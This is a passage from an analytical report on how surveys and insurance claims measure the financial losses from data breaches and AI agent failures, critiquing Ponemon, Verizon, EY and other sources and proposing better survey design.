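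Russell's more theoretical complaint was that Ponemon adds together two kinds of cost. The bill for an investigation is an accounting cost, which the company has already paid and recorded in its books. The profit lost if customers leave is a forecast, which economists would discount for time and risk. Ponemon called these forecasts opportunity costs, but economists use that term for the value of the best alternative someone gives up. On this view, the total matches neither the company's accounts nor a proper economic estimate.

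Combining money already spent with future losses seems less serious than the guesswork. An analyst can legitimately add past spending to the present value of future losses if the same rules apply to both. But the survey is inconsistent about which future costs it includes. It counts lost profits from customers who may leave, but not the extra security spending that a breach often forces on a company. Russell wanted to include that spending. There is a case for leaving it out, since some of it buys protection against later breaches, but then the survey's total can't be described as covering everything that follows from a breach.

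Russell also compared two hypothetical companies. One investigates as little as possible and leaves its customers to deal with the consequences, while the other investigates properly and helps the people affected. The first company would report the lower cost. The survey counts third-party losses only where the organisation pays for them, through compensation, credit monitoring or fines, so a low figure may mean that somebody else bore the cost.

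The guesses about customers probably distort the total less than they used to. Russell counted 68% of the estimate in the edition under review as indirect costs. In 2025, the entire lost-business category made up 31% of the total, including downtime, which a company can estimate much better.

### How one answer can decide a survey's total

The average has stayed between $3.86 million and $4.99 million since 2018, a narrow range for losses of this kind, partly because it leaves out the largest breaches. It therefore describes only medium-sized breaches, and a company that holds 50 million customer records cannot use it to estimate its worst case. The headline figure also comes with no median or high percentile to show how widely costs vary. CISA found averages from $394,000 to $19.9 million in American loss databases, and concluded that the mean represents cyber losses poorly.

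Simply putting the large breaches back in would create a different problem, which Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, worked out in detail. The two Microsoft researchers were writing about surveys of the general public, but the argument applies to any heavy-tailed loss. A survey that samples people evenly does not sample losses evenly, because most of the money sits with a few of them. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index a above 1, the worst fraction p of cases accounts for this share of the total:

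share = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail index a | Share of the total in the worst 1% of cases | Share in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 37% |
| 1.32 (American household wealth) | 33% | 48% |
| 1.05 (complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre) | 80% | 87% |

In a survey of 1,000 American households, the estimate for a third of the country's wealth would depend on the richest ten or so. Cybercrime losses are harder to estimate because most people have none to report. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the estimate depends on 20 answers, and each victim is 5% of the group. If losses were as concentrated among victims as wealth is among households, the victim with the largest loss would account for about half the total.

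Errors in reported losses don't cancel out. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so a respondent can understate a loss by at most its true amount but can overstate it by any amount.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 firms, out of 400,000 that use agents, what agent failures cost them last year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) 980 firms lost nothing, 19 lost $10,000 each and one lost $20,000. The sample total is $210,000, and each firm stands for 400, so the national estimate is $84 million. Now suppose that the manager at the last firm types two zeros too many and enters $2 million:

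19 × $10,000 + $2,000,000 = $2,190,000

$2,190,000 × 400 = $876 million

The one wrong answer accounts for $800 million of the total. If the manager had forgotten the loss and entered zero, the estimate would have fallen by only $8 million. The median loss among the victims is $10,000 in all three cases.

One or two wrong answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission discarded the answers of two of its nearly 5,000 respondents, one because it didn't describe identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate. Recording errors can have the same effect. In 1983, a single wrongly recorded answer added $1 trillion to the Federal Reserve's estimate of American household wealth.

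Who responds to a survey can affect its estimate as much as what they answer. If only a small share of people are victims, but victims are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey will overstate that share about fivefold. If 1% of people have had a loss and another 1% habitually make things up, as many as half the reported losses could be false.

Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration. That rule is a bit too strict for IBM's survey, because all of its respondents have had a breach, so the rarity of victims isn't a problem, and IBM doesn't scale the average up to a national total. If one of 600 organisations reported a loss of $50 million when its true loss was $5 million, the average would rise by $75,000, or less than 2%. The argument applies much more strongly to the industry figures, since the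 same mistake in a group of 12 healthcare organisations would raise the average by $3.75 million.

In a survey that aimed to estimate national losses from agents, a few very large answers could make up most of the total. Deleting them wouldn't solve the problem, because a real $2 million loss belongs in the total. The American survey of household finances, which Florêncio and Herley describe, is a better precedent. Its researchers sampled 3,824 households evenly, added 438 from the richest groups and worked hard to get those wealthy households to answer. A survey of deployers could similarly recruit extra firms that rely heavily on agents. It could also ask for documents to support every large loss.

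### The 2015 dispute over cost per record

People multiply the cost per record by the number of records they hold, which is unreliable because it assumes that the total cost rises in proportion to the number of records. Some costs, such as postage, do, but the fee for investigating how an intruder got in may be much the same for 5,000 records as for 50,000.

In the 2014 analysis, Jacobs used Ponemon's own data to test the assumption that the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records. Ponemon had calculated the cost per record by dividing total losses by total records. In 2014, $356,965,434 divided by 1,774,335 records gave $201. Multiplying each breach's records by this figure explained only 2% of the variation in cost for 2014, and the equivalent calculation for 2013 explained 13%. A straight line with a fixed cost per breach fitted better, and for 2013 it gave $2.33 million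 per breach plus $107 per record.

Jacobs then fitted a line to the logarithms of cost and records, which allows cost to grow more slowly than the number of records:

ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records)

If cost were proportional to records, the 0.76 would be 1. On this line, ten times as many records means not quite six times the cost. The model explained 51% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, which isn't comparable with the 2% and 13%. A fairer test is the average error in dollars, which fell only 10%, from $2.69 million with Ponemon's method to $2.41 million. Jacobs showed convincingly that cost isn't proportional to records, but the number of records alone was a poor predictor of cost whichever formula one used.

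The following year Jacobs helped write Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which took the argument to a much larger audience. Verizon obtained 191 cyber insurance claims from NetDiligence, a company that collects claims data from insurers. Dividing total payouts by total records gave 58 cents a record, compared with Ponemon's $201.

Verizon itself called the 58 cents a very poor estimate of loss. It acknowledged that the gap arose partly because Ponemon left out breaches above 100,000 records and partly because claims omit soft costs. Very large breaches can sharply lower the average cost per record. Suppose 190 breaches each expose 10,000 records and cost $200,000, or $20 a record. Adding one breach that exposes 100 million records and costs $20 million lowers the average to 57 cents a record.

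Verizon's alternative was again a regression on logarithms. Its published estimates fit the formula

cost ≈ $3,620 × records^0.424

so that ten times as many records multiplies the cost by about 2.65.

| Records | At $201 a record | Verizon's estimate | Verizon's estimate per record | 95% range for a single breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,100 | $25,450 | $255 | $1,170 to $555,660 |
| 10,000 | $2.0 million | $178,960 | $18 | $8,280 to $3.9 million |
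| 100,000 | $20.1 million | $474,600 | $4.75 | $21,900 to $10.3 million |
| 10 million | $2.0 billion | $3.3 million | $0.33 | $150,700 to $73.9 million |

The last row is unfair to Ponemon, which advised against using its figure for breaches above 100,000 records. The model explained 54% of the variation, again on a logarithmic scale. Once Verizon accounted for the number of records, no other feature of a breach in the data, such as whether an insider had caused it, made a difference.

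Verizon called its estimates expected losses, but each is the geometric midpoint of the range for a single breach, which is the median if the logarithms of cost scatter symmetrically around the line. The mean is higher, and if the scatter is normally distributed, the width of the ranges implies a mean more than three times the figure in the table.

Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, replied within days. Ponemon Institute (2015) objected that Verizon had relied on a secondary source. It said that insurance claims include only direct costs, that many organisations have no insurance, and that nobody had tested whether the claims were accurate. In an interview for Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Measure Data Breach Costs?* (2015), Ponemon added that policy limits are often lower than the damage and said that cost rises linearly with the size of the breach. He accepted that the cost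 per record falls in larger breaches, but by less than Verizon's estimates implied.

Ponemon is right about the insurance claims. An insurer's payment is not the same as the insured's loss, and uninsured firms may well differ from insured ones, so the 58-cent figure does not measure what a breach costs the company.

Verizon is right that cost does not rise in proportion to the number of records. The best evidence is Ponemon's own data, in which Jacobs found an exponent of 0.76, where a proportional relation would give 1. The true exponent is probably higher than Verizon's 0.424, though, because policy limits cap the payouts for the largest breaches and so flatten the line. Ponemon's point about limits is therefore a reason to think Verizon's estimate is too low, but it doesn't justify using a single cost per record.

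Ponemon also argued that the institute's average total cost, $3.5 million in 2014, fell inside Verizon's confidence interval for breaches of 10,000 to 100,000 records. It does fall inside the range for a single breach, but that range is so wide that it also includes $25,000. Verizon gave a separate range for the average loss, which runs from $366,500 to $614,600 at 100,000 records. The argument fails because the institute's average is nearly six times the upper end of that range.

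Ponemon was half right to object that logarithmic regression is hard to justify for data that don't come from a scientific sample. Verizon's confidence intervals do assume something like a random sample of breaches, and 191 insurance claims are not one. But taking logarithms doesn't cause this problem, and a simple average of an unscientific sample is no more trustworthy. Ponemon also said that insurers use its data to set premiums, which shows that the data are popular but not that they are accurate.

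The two sources may disagree less than the argument suggested. Breaches in American editions of the survey from around 2010 averaged about 28,000 records. For a breach of that size, Verizon's formula gives a median cost of about $280,000, which converts to a mean of roughly $900,000. Russell reported that 68% of the cost in the earlier edition was indirect. If the same share applies to Ponemon's $3.5 million, the direct cost was about $1.1 million. These inputs come from different years and countries, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gap came from indirect costs and from comparing a mean with a median.

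### What the survey is still good for

In a post, Russell rejected the headline cost per record but thought some of the relative figures might be informative, especially for direct costs, which the interviewees are qualified to estimate. Shostack had co-written that security surveys had "too many flaws to be useful as sources of evidence", but wanted to allow a small exception for some of them in Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011).

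Comparisons within one edition are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because the same biases may affect both figures. In the 2025 report, breaches caused by an insider's error cost $3.62 million on average, about a quarter less than those caused by a malicious insider. An agent's accidental disclosure of records is probably more like an insider's error. Organisations took an average of 213 days to find and contain such errors, which suggests that deployers may not notice an agent's mistake immediately.

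The survey cannot be used to estimate how often breaches occur, because every organisation in it has had one. A deployer needs another source to estimate how often its agent is likely to cause a breach.

The list of cost components is the most useful part, and it doesn't depend on the sample. A deployer can go through it and enter its own figures. In the following example, with invented inputs throughout, an agent emails customer records to the wrong company:

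| Cost | Calculation for 4,000 records | 4,000 records | 8,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 120 hours at $100 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Legal advice on notification | Fixed fee | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Letters to customers | 4,000 at $2 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Help desk | 400 calls at $15 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Credit monitoring | 800 customers at $10 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Lost customers | 40 customers at $300 profit | $12,000 | $24,000 |
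| Total | | $71,000 | $105,000 |

Doubling the number of records raises the itemised estimate by 48%, because the first two items stay the same. Using IBM's 2024 average of $169 a record would double the estimate, from $676,000 to $1.35 million. The itemised estimate may also turn out to be wrong, but the deployer can see which item was wrong and correct it after the first real incident.

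## Survey estimates of losses from AI

IBM's survey covers only organisations that have had a breach. Other surveys cover financial losses from AI more broadly, and their results vary widely. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) reported that 99% of the companies it surveyed had lost money because of AI-related risks. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, only one in five insurance professionals knew of a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year.

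### The main surveys

In the summer of 2025, EY ran an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives who had some responsibility for AI at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 64% of the companies had lost more than $1 million, and the average loss was $4.4 million. The survey asked about financial losses from "AI-related risks", apparently without a time limit, so the $4.4 million could cover everything since a company first used AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* describes the British losses as occurring over the past year, but EY gives no period.

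The polling firm Opinium surveyed 1,250 business leaders for Gallagher (2026) in November and December 2025. The survey also included insurance professionals for the first time, though Gallagher doesn't say how many. One in five of the insurance professionals said a client had experienced "loss or claims due to AI-related risks" in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of these cases. Gallagher doesn't give a dollar figure for the losses.

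In IBM's 2026 survey of 602 breached organisations, 21% reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM reports that breaches involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. Incidents involving shadow AI, which employees use without approval, cost $5.39 million.

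Two 2026 surveys give figures specifically for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* (2026) reports that 65% had at least one agent-related incident in the past 12 months, and that 35% reported financial losses as a result. The software company AvePoint surveyed 750 IT leaders, and 88.4% reported an agent-related security breach over 12 months, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Neither survey gives a dollar amount for losses. WitnessAI (2026) gives one for all AI-related incidents, based on a survey of 300 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

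| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Executives at very large companies | A financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |
| AvePoint, via Enterprise DNA | IT leaders | An agent-related security breach in 12 months | 88.4% |
| WitnessAI | Executives | Investigating an AI-related security or operational incident in 12 months | 86% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, via TechIntelPro | IT and security staff | An agent-related incident in 12 months | 65% |
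| IBM | Breached organisations | An attack on AI models or applications | 21% |
| Gallagher | Insurance professionals | A client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year | 20% |

### What counts as a loss

The most common risks in EY's survey were non-compliance with AI regulations (57% of companies), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). The British list in EY's release also includes poor training data and high energy use. Missing an energy target may cost a company nothing, and the electricity bill is an ordinary cost of running AI. A company that spent $2 million complying with a new law could also have reported that as a loss. The percentages are shares of companies, not of the $4.4 million, so nobody can subtract compliance costs from that figure to find the losses caused by failures.

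Gallagher's phrase is just as broad. The survey's list of AI risks includes fraud, strikes over job losses and shareholder action over poor returns. An insurance professional with that list in mind could count a deepfake fraud, or a disappointing project that ended in a lawsuit. But Rosanes quotes the one-in-five figure in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, an article about agents, which makes the figure look like evidence of agent failures.

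IBM separates criminals' use of AI from attacks on a company's own AI. The $6 million average in its press release is for attacks by outsiders who used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of agent failures. The 21% figure is more relevant because it includes prompt injection, but it leaves out agents' own errors, which make up most of the public incidents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's 65% and AvePoint's 88.4% cover only agents, but they count incidents, which may cost very little. WitnessAI included operational incidents as well as security ones, and found that 30% of respondents had cost overruns from poorly governed AI. It is unclear whether those respondents included the overruns in their incident costs.

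Even "financial loss" can mean different things in the same survey. In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, 23% of organisations that had an attack on their AI listed financial loss as an effect, although breaches of this kind cost $4.46 million on average. The other 77% presumably also spent money on investigators and staff time but did not count it as a financial loss. The Cloud Security Alliance's 35% may leave out the same costs.

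### Whether respondents could know the amount

EY's respondents included chief marketing officers and chief executives as well as technology heads. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. The share was 6% among chief executives and 3% among chief marketing officers. Few marketing chiefs could probably add up the AI losses of a company with over $1 billion in revenue, though an executive who failed the test might still know what an incident cost. Because the survey was anonymous, EY could not have checked the answers against company accounts.

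IT staff are more likely to know about an incident but less likely to know what it cost. They can also miss incidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Answers may also depend on seniority. In WitnessAI's survey, 68% of top executives had full confidence in their visibility into AI tools and agents, compared with 46% of vice presidents.

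Insurance professionals see claims files, so they should have better information about the cases they handle. But they don't see losses that clients never report, and a file may contain no mention of AI.

In 2025, 13% of organisations told IBM that their AI had been attacked, and another 8% were unsure. If all the unsure organisations had been attacked, the true rate would already have been 21%, the same as the rate reported in 2026. Better detection could therefore explain part of the reported rise.

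### How ranges become averages

EY compares companies that lost $1 million or less with companies that lost more than $10 million, so respondents probably chose from ranges. To calculate an average from ranges, an analyst has to assign a dollar value to each one.

Suppose that of 100 companies, 1 lost nothing, 35 lost up to $1 million, 50 lost between $1 million and $10 million, and 14 lost more than $10 million. The split is invented, but it fits the published 99% and 64%. The average among the 99 companies with losses depends heavily on the values chosen:

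| Value given to each band | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The bottom of each band | $1.9 million |
| Midpoints, with $10 million for the top band | $4.4 million |
| Midpoints, with $20 million for the top band | $5.8 million |

EY calls its average conservative, which might mean that it used a low value for the top band. But midpoints overstate the average when losses are heavy-tailed, because most losses in a band lie near the bottom. If losses between $1 million and $10 million follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, their mean is about $2.6 million, well below the midpoint of $5.5 million. Using $2.6 million lowers the $4.4 million in the table to $2.9 million.

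WitnessAI published the share of respondents in each cost range but not an average. Of its respondents, 17% put their annual costs between $10 million and $24.9 million. That group alone adds between $1.7 million and $4.2 million to the average across all respondents.

Two of WitnessAI's other figures are hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 43% reported at least $2 million in costs from all AI-related incidents over the year, but only 21% reported a single security incident that cost $1 million or more. At least 22% must therefore have reached $2 million without any security incident that cost $1 million or more. If all their incidents were security incidents, each of these organisations had at least three. Operational incidents could explain some of the gap, and many respondents may have been guessing.

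### Sponsors that sell a remedy

Each of these sponsors sells products or services that a company worried about AI might buy. Token Security, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, sells security for agents, and WitnessAI and AvePoint sell software for controlling AI or company data. EY launched AI risk management products in June 2025, four months before it published its survey. Gallagher arranges insurance, and its reinsurance arm used the one-in-five figure in a report that presents AI liability cover as a growing market (*Gallagher Re*, 2026).

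A survey's sponsor can influence the results without inventing anything, by asking broad questions and highlighting the most alarming answers. WitnessAI led its press release with the 43% of respondents who reported annual costs of $2 million or more. It could have led instead with the 79% who reported no single security incident costing $1 million.

The conflict of interest matters most when the sponsor recommends a product or service. EY reports that companies with losses above $10 million had an average of 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that lost $1 million or less. Better controls may well prevent losses, but companies that use AI more also have more chances to lose money.

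Sponsorship can't explain all the differences between the surveys. Gallagher would benefit from a high figure as much as the other sponsors, yet its survey has the lowest rate in the table.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from what each survey counted and whom it asked. If the Cloud Security Alliance's 35% is a share of those with incidents, as its wording suggests, about 23% of all respondents reported a financial loss from agents. Multiplying IBM's 2025 figures of 13% and 23% shows that 3% of breached organisations had a financial loss from an attack on their AI. In EY's survey, which covered AI-related risks of any kind, 99% reported financial losses.

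Large companies are also more likely to have a loss because they have more opportunities for something to go wrong. If each of 50 departments has an independent 5% chance of an AI-related loss in a year (invented figures), the chance that the company has at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. EY's 99% is therefore believable if small losses count, but it is almost useless for estimating how often AI fails.

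Gallagher's 20% is the share of insurance professionals who reported at least one client with an AI-related loss, not the share of clients who had one. If each professional deals with 200 clients, and 0.11% of clients have such a loss each year, the chance of a professional seeing at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9989²⁰⁰, or about 20%. With only 20 clients each, the same result would require a loss rate of about 1.1%, ten times as high. Several people at the same insurer could also have reported the same client.

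Survey results differ even on how many companies use agents. A Ponemon survey published in March 2026 found that 38% of organisations had fully or partially adopted agentic AI, according to ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*. In AvePoint's survey, 88.4% of organisations reported an agent-related breach. The two figures can't describe the same population unless many of the breaches involved agents that the organisations had not officially adopted. Ponemon's definition required an AI that can "learn on its own", which may have excluded some agents that AvePoint's respondents counted.

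Some differences arise only when others repeat the results. In Gallagher's survey, insurance fully covered just over half of the losses, but Insurance Journal (2026) left out "fully", so readers could assume that the rest had no cover at all. IBM said that one in four malicious breaches involved attackers using AI, while Baker Donelson wrote that more than one in four organisations had experienced such an attack. If about half of breaches are malicious, as in 2025, IBM's figure amounts to only about one in eight breached organisations.

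### What surveys can add

Despite these problems, surveys can capture losses that no other source covers. Insurance claims omit the losses of uninsured companies and losses below an insured company's deductible. Anonymity may also persuade companies to report failures they would never publicise. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk is in silent cover, so even insurers can't easily find the relevant losses in their own records.

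Surveys are also quick. EY published its results within a few months of questioning the executives, whereas a liability claim can take years to settle. Unlike incident databases, surveys can include companies that had no losses, and without those companies nobody can calculate how common losses are.

The surveys so far indicate that many large organisations have had AI-related incidents and that some have lost money. None of them provides an incident rate per task or a reliable distribution of costs for agents.

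### A better survey

A better survey would start with a random sample from a business register, including companies that don't use agents. It would need enough respondents to produce reliable estimates for smaller groups. EY reports that all 30 respondents in Singapore had losses, but even if they were a random sample, a true rate as low as about 90% would produce that result 5% of the time. The researchers should also publish the response rate and ask companies that declined a few short questions, to check whether companies with losses were more willing to take part.

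If a survey oversamples companies that use agents heavily, the researchers must weight the answers by each group's share of all companies. In a hypothetical example, 10% of companies use agents heavily, and 20% of these have a loss, compared with 2% of the rest. If each group makes up half the sample, 11% of respondents have a loss, but the national rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

Survey questions should cover a fixed period, such as one calendar year, and ask for the date of each failure so that respondents don't include memorable ones from earlier years. They should also ask how many tasks the agents ran, so that researchers can calculate a failure rate, such as four failures in 200,000 tasks, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow. Some costs arrive late, so the researchers could contact the same companies again after a year.

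For each event, the company would say whether the cause was the agent's own error, manipulation by an outsider, or something else. It would separately record fraud by criminals using their own AI, routine compliance spending and abandoned projects, and leave them out of the total. The company would itemise staff hours, outside fees, lost profit and compensation, and list any money it recovered. Someone from finance and someone who worked on the incident should answer the cost questions together. They should be able to answer "don't know", as IBM's respondents could.

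One mistaken answer can dominate a survey's total, so researchers should ask for supporting documents, such as invoices, payroll records or an insurer's assessment, for any loss above, say, $100,000. If a company won't share them, an independent auditor could inspect them and confirm only the amount. The researchers should keep large undocumented losses in the data but show the total with and without them.

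Researchers should publish the number of companies with no loss, the median and high percentiles of the other companies' losses, and the share of the total that comes from the five largest losses. Exact amounts are better than ranges. If companies will only give ranges, researchers should publish the number of answers in each range and the value they used for the top one, so that others can recalculate the average.

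## Insurance claims and premiums as evidence of loss

Insurance claims avoid two weaknesses of surveys. An insurer checks the size of a loss before it pays, and it knows how many of its customers had no loss. Insurers have so far confirmed few claims involving AI, and most of the examples they give are not failures of deployed agents. The number is small partly because claims miss many losses, but it is also some evidence that very expensive agent failures have been rare among insured companies.

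### How an incident becomes a claims record

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent overwrites the firm's order database. The loss will appear in claims data only if someone at the firm realises that a policy might cover it and notifies the insurer in time. Many liability policies cover only claims that the insured reports during the policy period or shortly afterwards. A firm may also not report a modest loss because it fears a higher premium.

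The insurer then compares the cause of the loss with the policy's wording. It can accept the claim, refuse it, or start paying while keeping the right to refuse later. If it accepts, an adjuster works out the amount from invoices, payroll and sales records. If the adjuster rejects $30,000 for salaries that the wholesaler would have paid anyway, $150,000 of the claim remains. After a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays $100,000. It closes the file once it expects no more bills.

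The record now contains a $100,000 payment for what the wholesaler considered a $180,000 loss. While the claim was open, the file also contained a reserve, the insurer's estimate of what it still had to pay. The incurred loss is the sum of payments and reserves. The file also has a code for the cause. If the claims handler chose "system failure" on the first day, the file may never include the fact that an agent was responsible.

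### What the newest claims studies report

NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) pools 10,402 claims from many insurers for incidents from 2020 to 2024. NetDiligence asks insurers for both the total cost of each incident and the amount they paid. The report's cost figures use the 9,171 claims with a reported cost of at least $1,000.

Two cyber insurers have published figures for their own customers. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policyholders. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives the Coalition report's main results. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers mid-size and large companies up to June 2026.

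| Source | Whose claims | Average cost | The typical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetDiligence, smaller firms | 8,936 claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion | $264,000 | 92% cost less than $500,000 |
| NetDiligence, large firms | 235 claims from firms with revenue of $2 billion or more | $10.3 million | 57% cost less than $1 million |
| Coalition | Policyholders in five countries, 2025 | $116,000 | 64% of closed claims cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket |
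| Resilience | Firms with average revenue of $2.04 billion, first half of 2026 | $470,000, counting only claims with a loss | 96.6% had no incurred loss |

None of these sources includes a median in its headline figures, but the last column shows roughly where it lies. The median claim from a large firm in NetDiligence's data cost less than $1 million, while the mean was more than ten times that. At Resilience, the median is zero, and the average cost per claim is about $16,000, rather than $470,000, when claims without a loss are included.

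Eight claims in NetDiligence's data exceed $100 million. They are fewer than one in a thousand of the claims but make up at least a quarter of the $4.8 billion total. The largest exceeds $500 million, and without it the average for large firms would fall from $10.3 million to $8.2 million or less. Company size doesn't reliably predict such losses, since two of the eight happened at firms with revenue under $700 million.

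The averages therefore change a lot from year to year, and those of different insurers can move in opposite directions. Coalition's average fell 19% in 2025. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the average claim from Chubb's American customers with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled that year, from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. Chubb's large customers may have had a worse year overall, or a few very expensive claims may have raised the average.

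Payment fraud is probably the nearest comparison for an agent that pays the wrong account. The insurer At-Bay found that criminals stole $285,000 on average in these frauds, and the largest single loss was $9.65 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. An agent might misdirect similar sums, but an honest supplier who is paid twice is more likely than a thief to return the money.

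Insurers can also calculate how often claims occur, because they know how many policies they sold. Coalition's claims rate was 1.54% in 2025. Multiplying that by the average cost gives about $1,800 a year per policyholder, which is the kind of figure nobody can yet calculate for agents. Resilience had 45.9 claims per 100 policies in half a year, roughly 30 times Coalition's annual rate. But only 3.4% of those claims had an incurred loss:

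45.9 × 3.4% ≈ 1.6 claims with a loss per 100 policies

Most of the gap probably exists because the insurers count different things as claims. Resilience's 3.4% is also likely to rise, because a lawsuit that a customer reported in June has had little time to produce a cost.

### Losses that claims miss

Companies without insurance don't appear in these figures, and they probably differ from companies that have it. Cyber insurers often require basic security controls before they sell a policy. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) reports that the severity of the insurer's cyber claims fell by half in the first half of 2025, and attributes this to better detection and response at larger companies. It also reports a widening gap between insured and uninsured firms. A fall in insured losses is therefore weak evidence about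 losses at small uninsured companies that give agents access to their bank accounts.

Even an insured loss may leave only a partial record. Take three losses of $20,000, $200,000 and $20 million, and a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit above it (all hypothetical):

| Loss | Insurer pays | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
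| $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| **Total: $20.22 million** | **$5.15 million** | **$15.07 million** |

The insurer pays about a quarter of the total. The average loss is $6.74 million, but an analyst who sees only the two payments would calculate an average of $2.58 million. If the $20 million loss is a lawsuit for which the insurer has so far reserved $300,000, the insurer's incurred total is only $450,000.

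Payments can also make the average loss look too high. Suppose there are 100 losses of $20,000, ten of $200,000 and one of $20 million. The average loss is about $216,000. The insurer pays nothing on the 100 small losses, and its payments on the other 11 average $591,000. An analyst who used that figure as the average loss would overstate it almost threefold, while missing 73% of the money lost and 90% of the events. Actuaries can correct for deductibles and limits statistically if they know each policy's terms, but published averages seldom come with those terms.

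In NetDiligence's data, smaller firms had to bear an average of about $40,000 before the insurer paid anything, and large firms $1.8 million. An agent at a large company could therefore cause a dozen $100,000 losses in a year without the insurer paying for any of them. High losses also exceed policy limits. At least 17% of the large firms' claims cost $10 million or more, so with a $5 million limit, the company would have borne at least half of each of those losses.

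Asking for the total cost of an incident, as NetDiligence does, removes part of this problem. But an insurer has little reason to investigate costs it will never pay, so the estimates above the limit are probably rough. NetDiligence found that payouts covered 69% of the cost at smaller firms and 27% at large ones. It gives the overall share as 32%, but each group accounts for about half the total cost, so the overall share should be near 48%. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured business.

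Some policies also have a waiting period, the number of hours an outage must last before the insurer pays for lost income. Resilience describes an attack that took Canvas, a learning platform used by thousands of schools and universities, offline at a busy time in the academic year. The outage stayed within common waiting periods, so it didn't lead to a business-interruption claim. Similarly, an agent that takes a web shop down for six hours could do real damage and leave no record in claims data.

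### What claims say about AI so far

Resilience found no incurred losses in the first half of 2026 from attack routes specific to AI, such as prompt injection and misuse of agents. Social engineering, or tricking a person into helping the attacker, accounted for 85.3% of its incurred losses. AI made some of these tricks more convincing. In one case, which was fraud rather than an agent failure, criminals used AI to clone the voices of a chief executive and a lawyer and persuaded a finance chief to wire money. The bank returned all of it.

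When few claims involve a loss, there may be none from attacks on AI systems even if such attacks cause some losses in the long run. If Resilience had 2,000 policies (an invented number), its rate of 1.6 per 100 would mean about 31 claims with a loss in the half-year. Even if attacks on AI systems caused 9% of such claims in the long run, there would be about a 5% chance that they caused none of the 31. The result is good evidence that these attacks don't yet cause most of the losses of Resilience's customers, but it can't rule out that they cause a few per cent.

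Resilience also had no business-interruption claims of any kind in that half-year. This may be the more useful result for agent failures, because an agent that wiped a large company's live database and stopped work there for days would probably lead to such a claim, however the insurer coded the cause.

The insurer Allianz sells many more kinds of policy. In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* reported a limited number of clearly confirmed AI losses and a large "grey area" where nobody can prove that AI was involved. By November, its business insurance arm was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026). The business insurance arm expects that such cases could easily cost the insurance industry about $100 million in total, but that AI would still not rank among the top 20 causes of loss.

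The examples in the November release are accidents that plaintiffs blame on AI safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder lawsuits over what executives said about AI. Neither involves the kind of failure that a deployer of a customer service or coding agent would worry about. The shareholder suits are increasing, with 22 filed in the United States by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. But most concern exaggerated product claims or a failure to warn investors, so a company can lose one even if its agents work perfectly.

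Allianz sorts AI losses into four groups. Agent failures belong mainly in direct AI losses, where a wrong action or output by the AI is the primary cause. Another group, AI-dependency losses, covers incidents that start for some other reason but last longer because the company relied on AI and has no adequate fallback. These losses are easy to overlook. If a warehouse loses power for an hour and then needs two days to restart because staff no longer know how to schedule deliveries without the agent, a claims handler would record the cause as a power failure.

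### Why few claims need not mean few losses

Much of cyber insurance was designed for attacks by intruders. Among the claims from smaller firms that NetDiligence could classify as criminal or not, 98% involved a crime. The rest, about 150 claims over five years, include staff mistakes, programming errors and system glitches. Most publicly recorded agent failures had no attacker, so cyber claims are probably a poor place to look for them.

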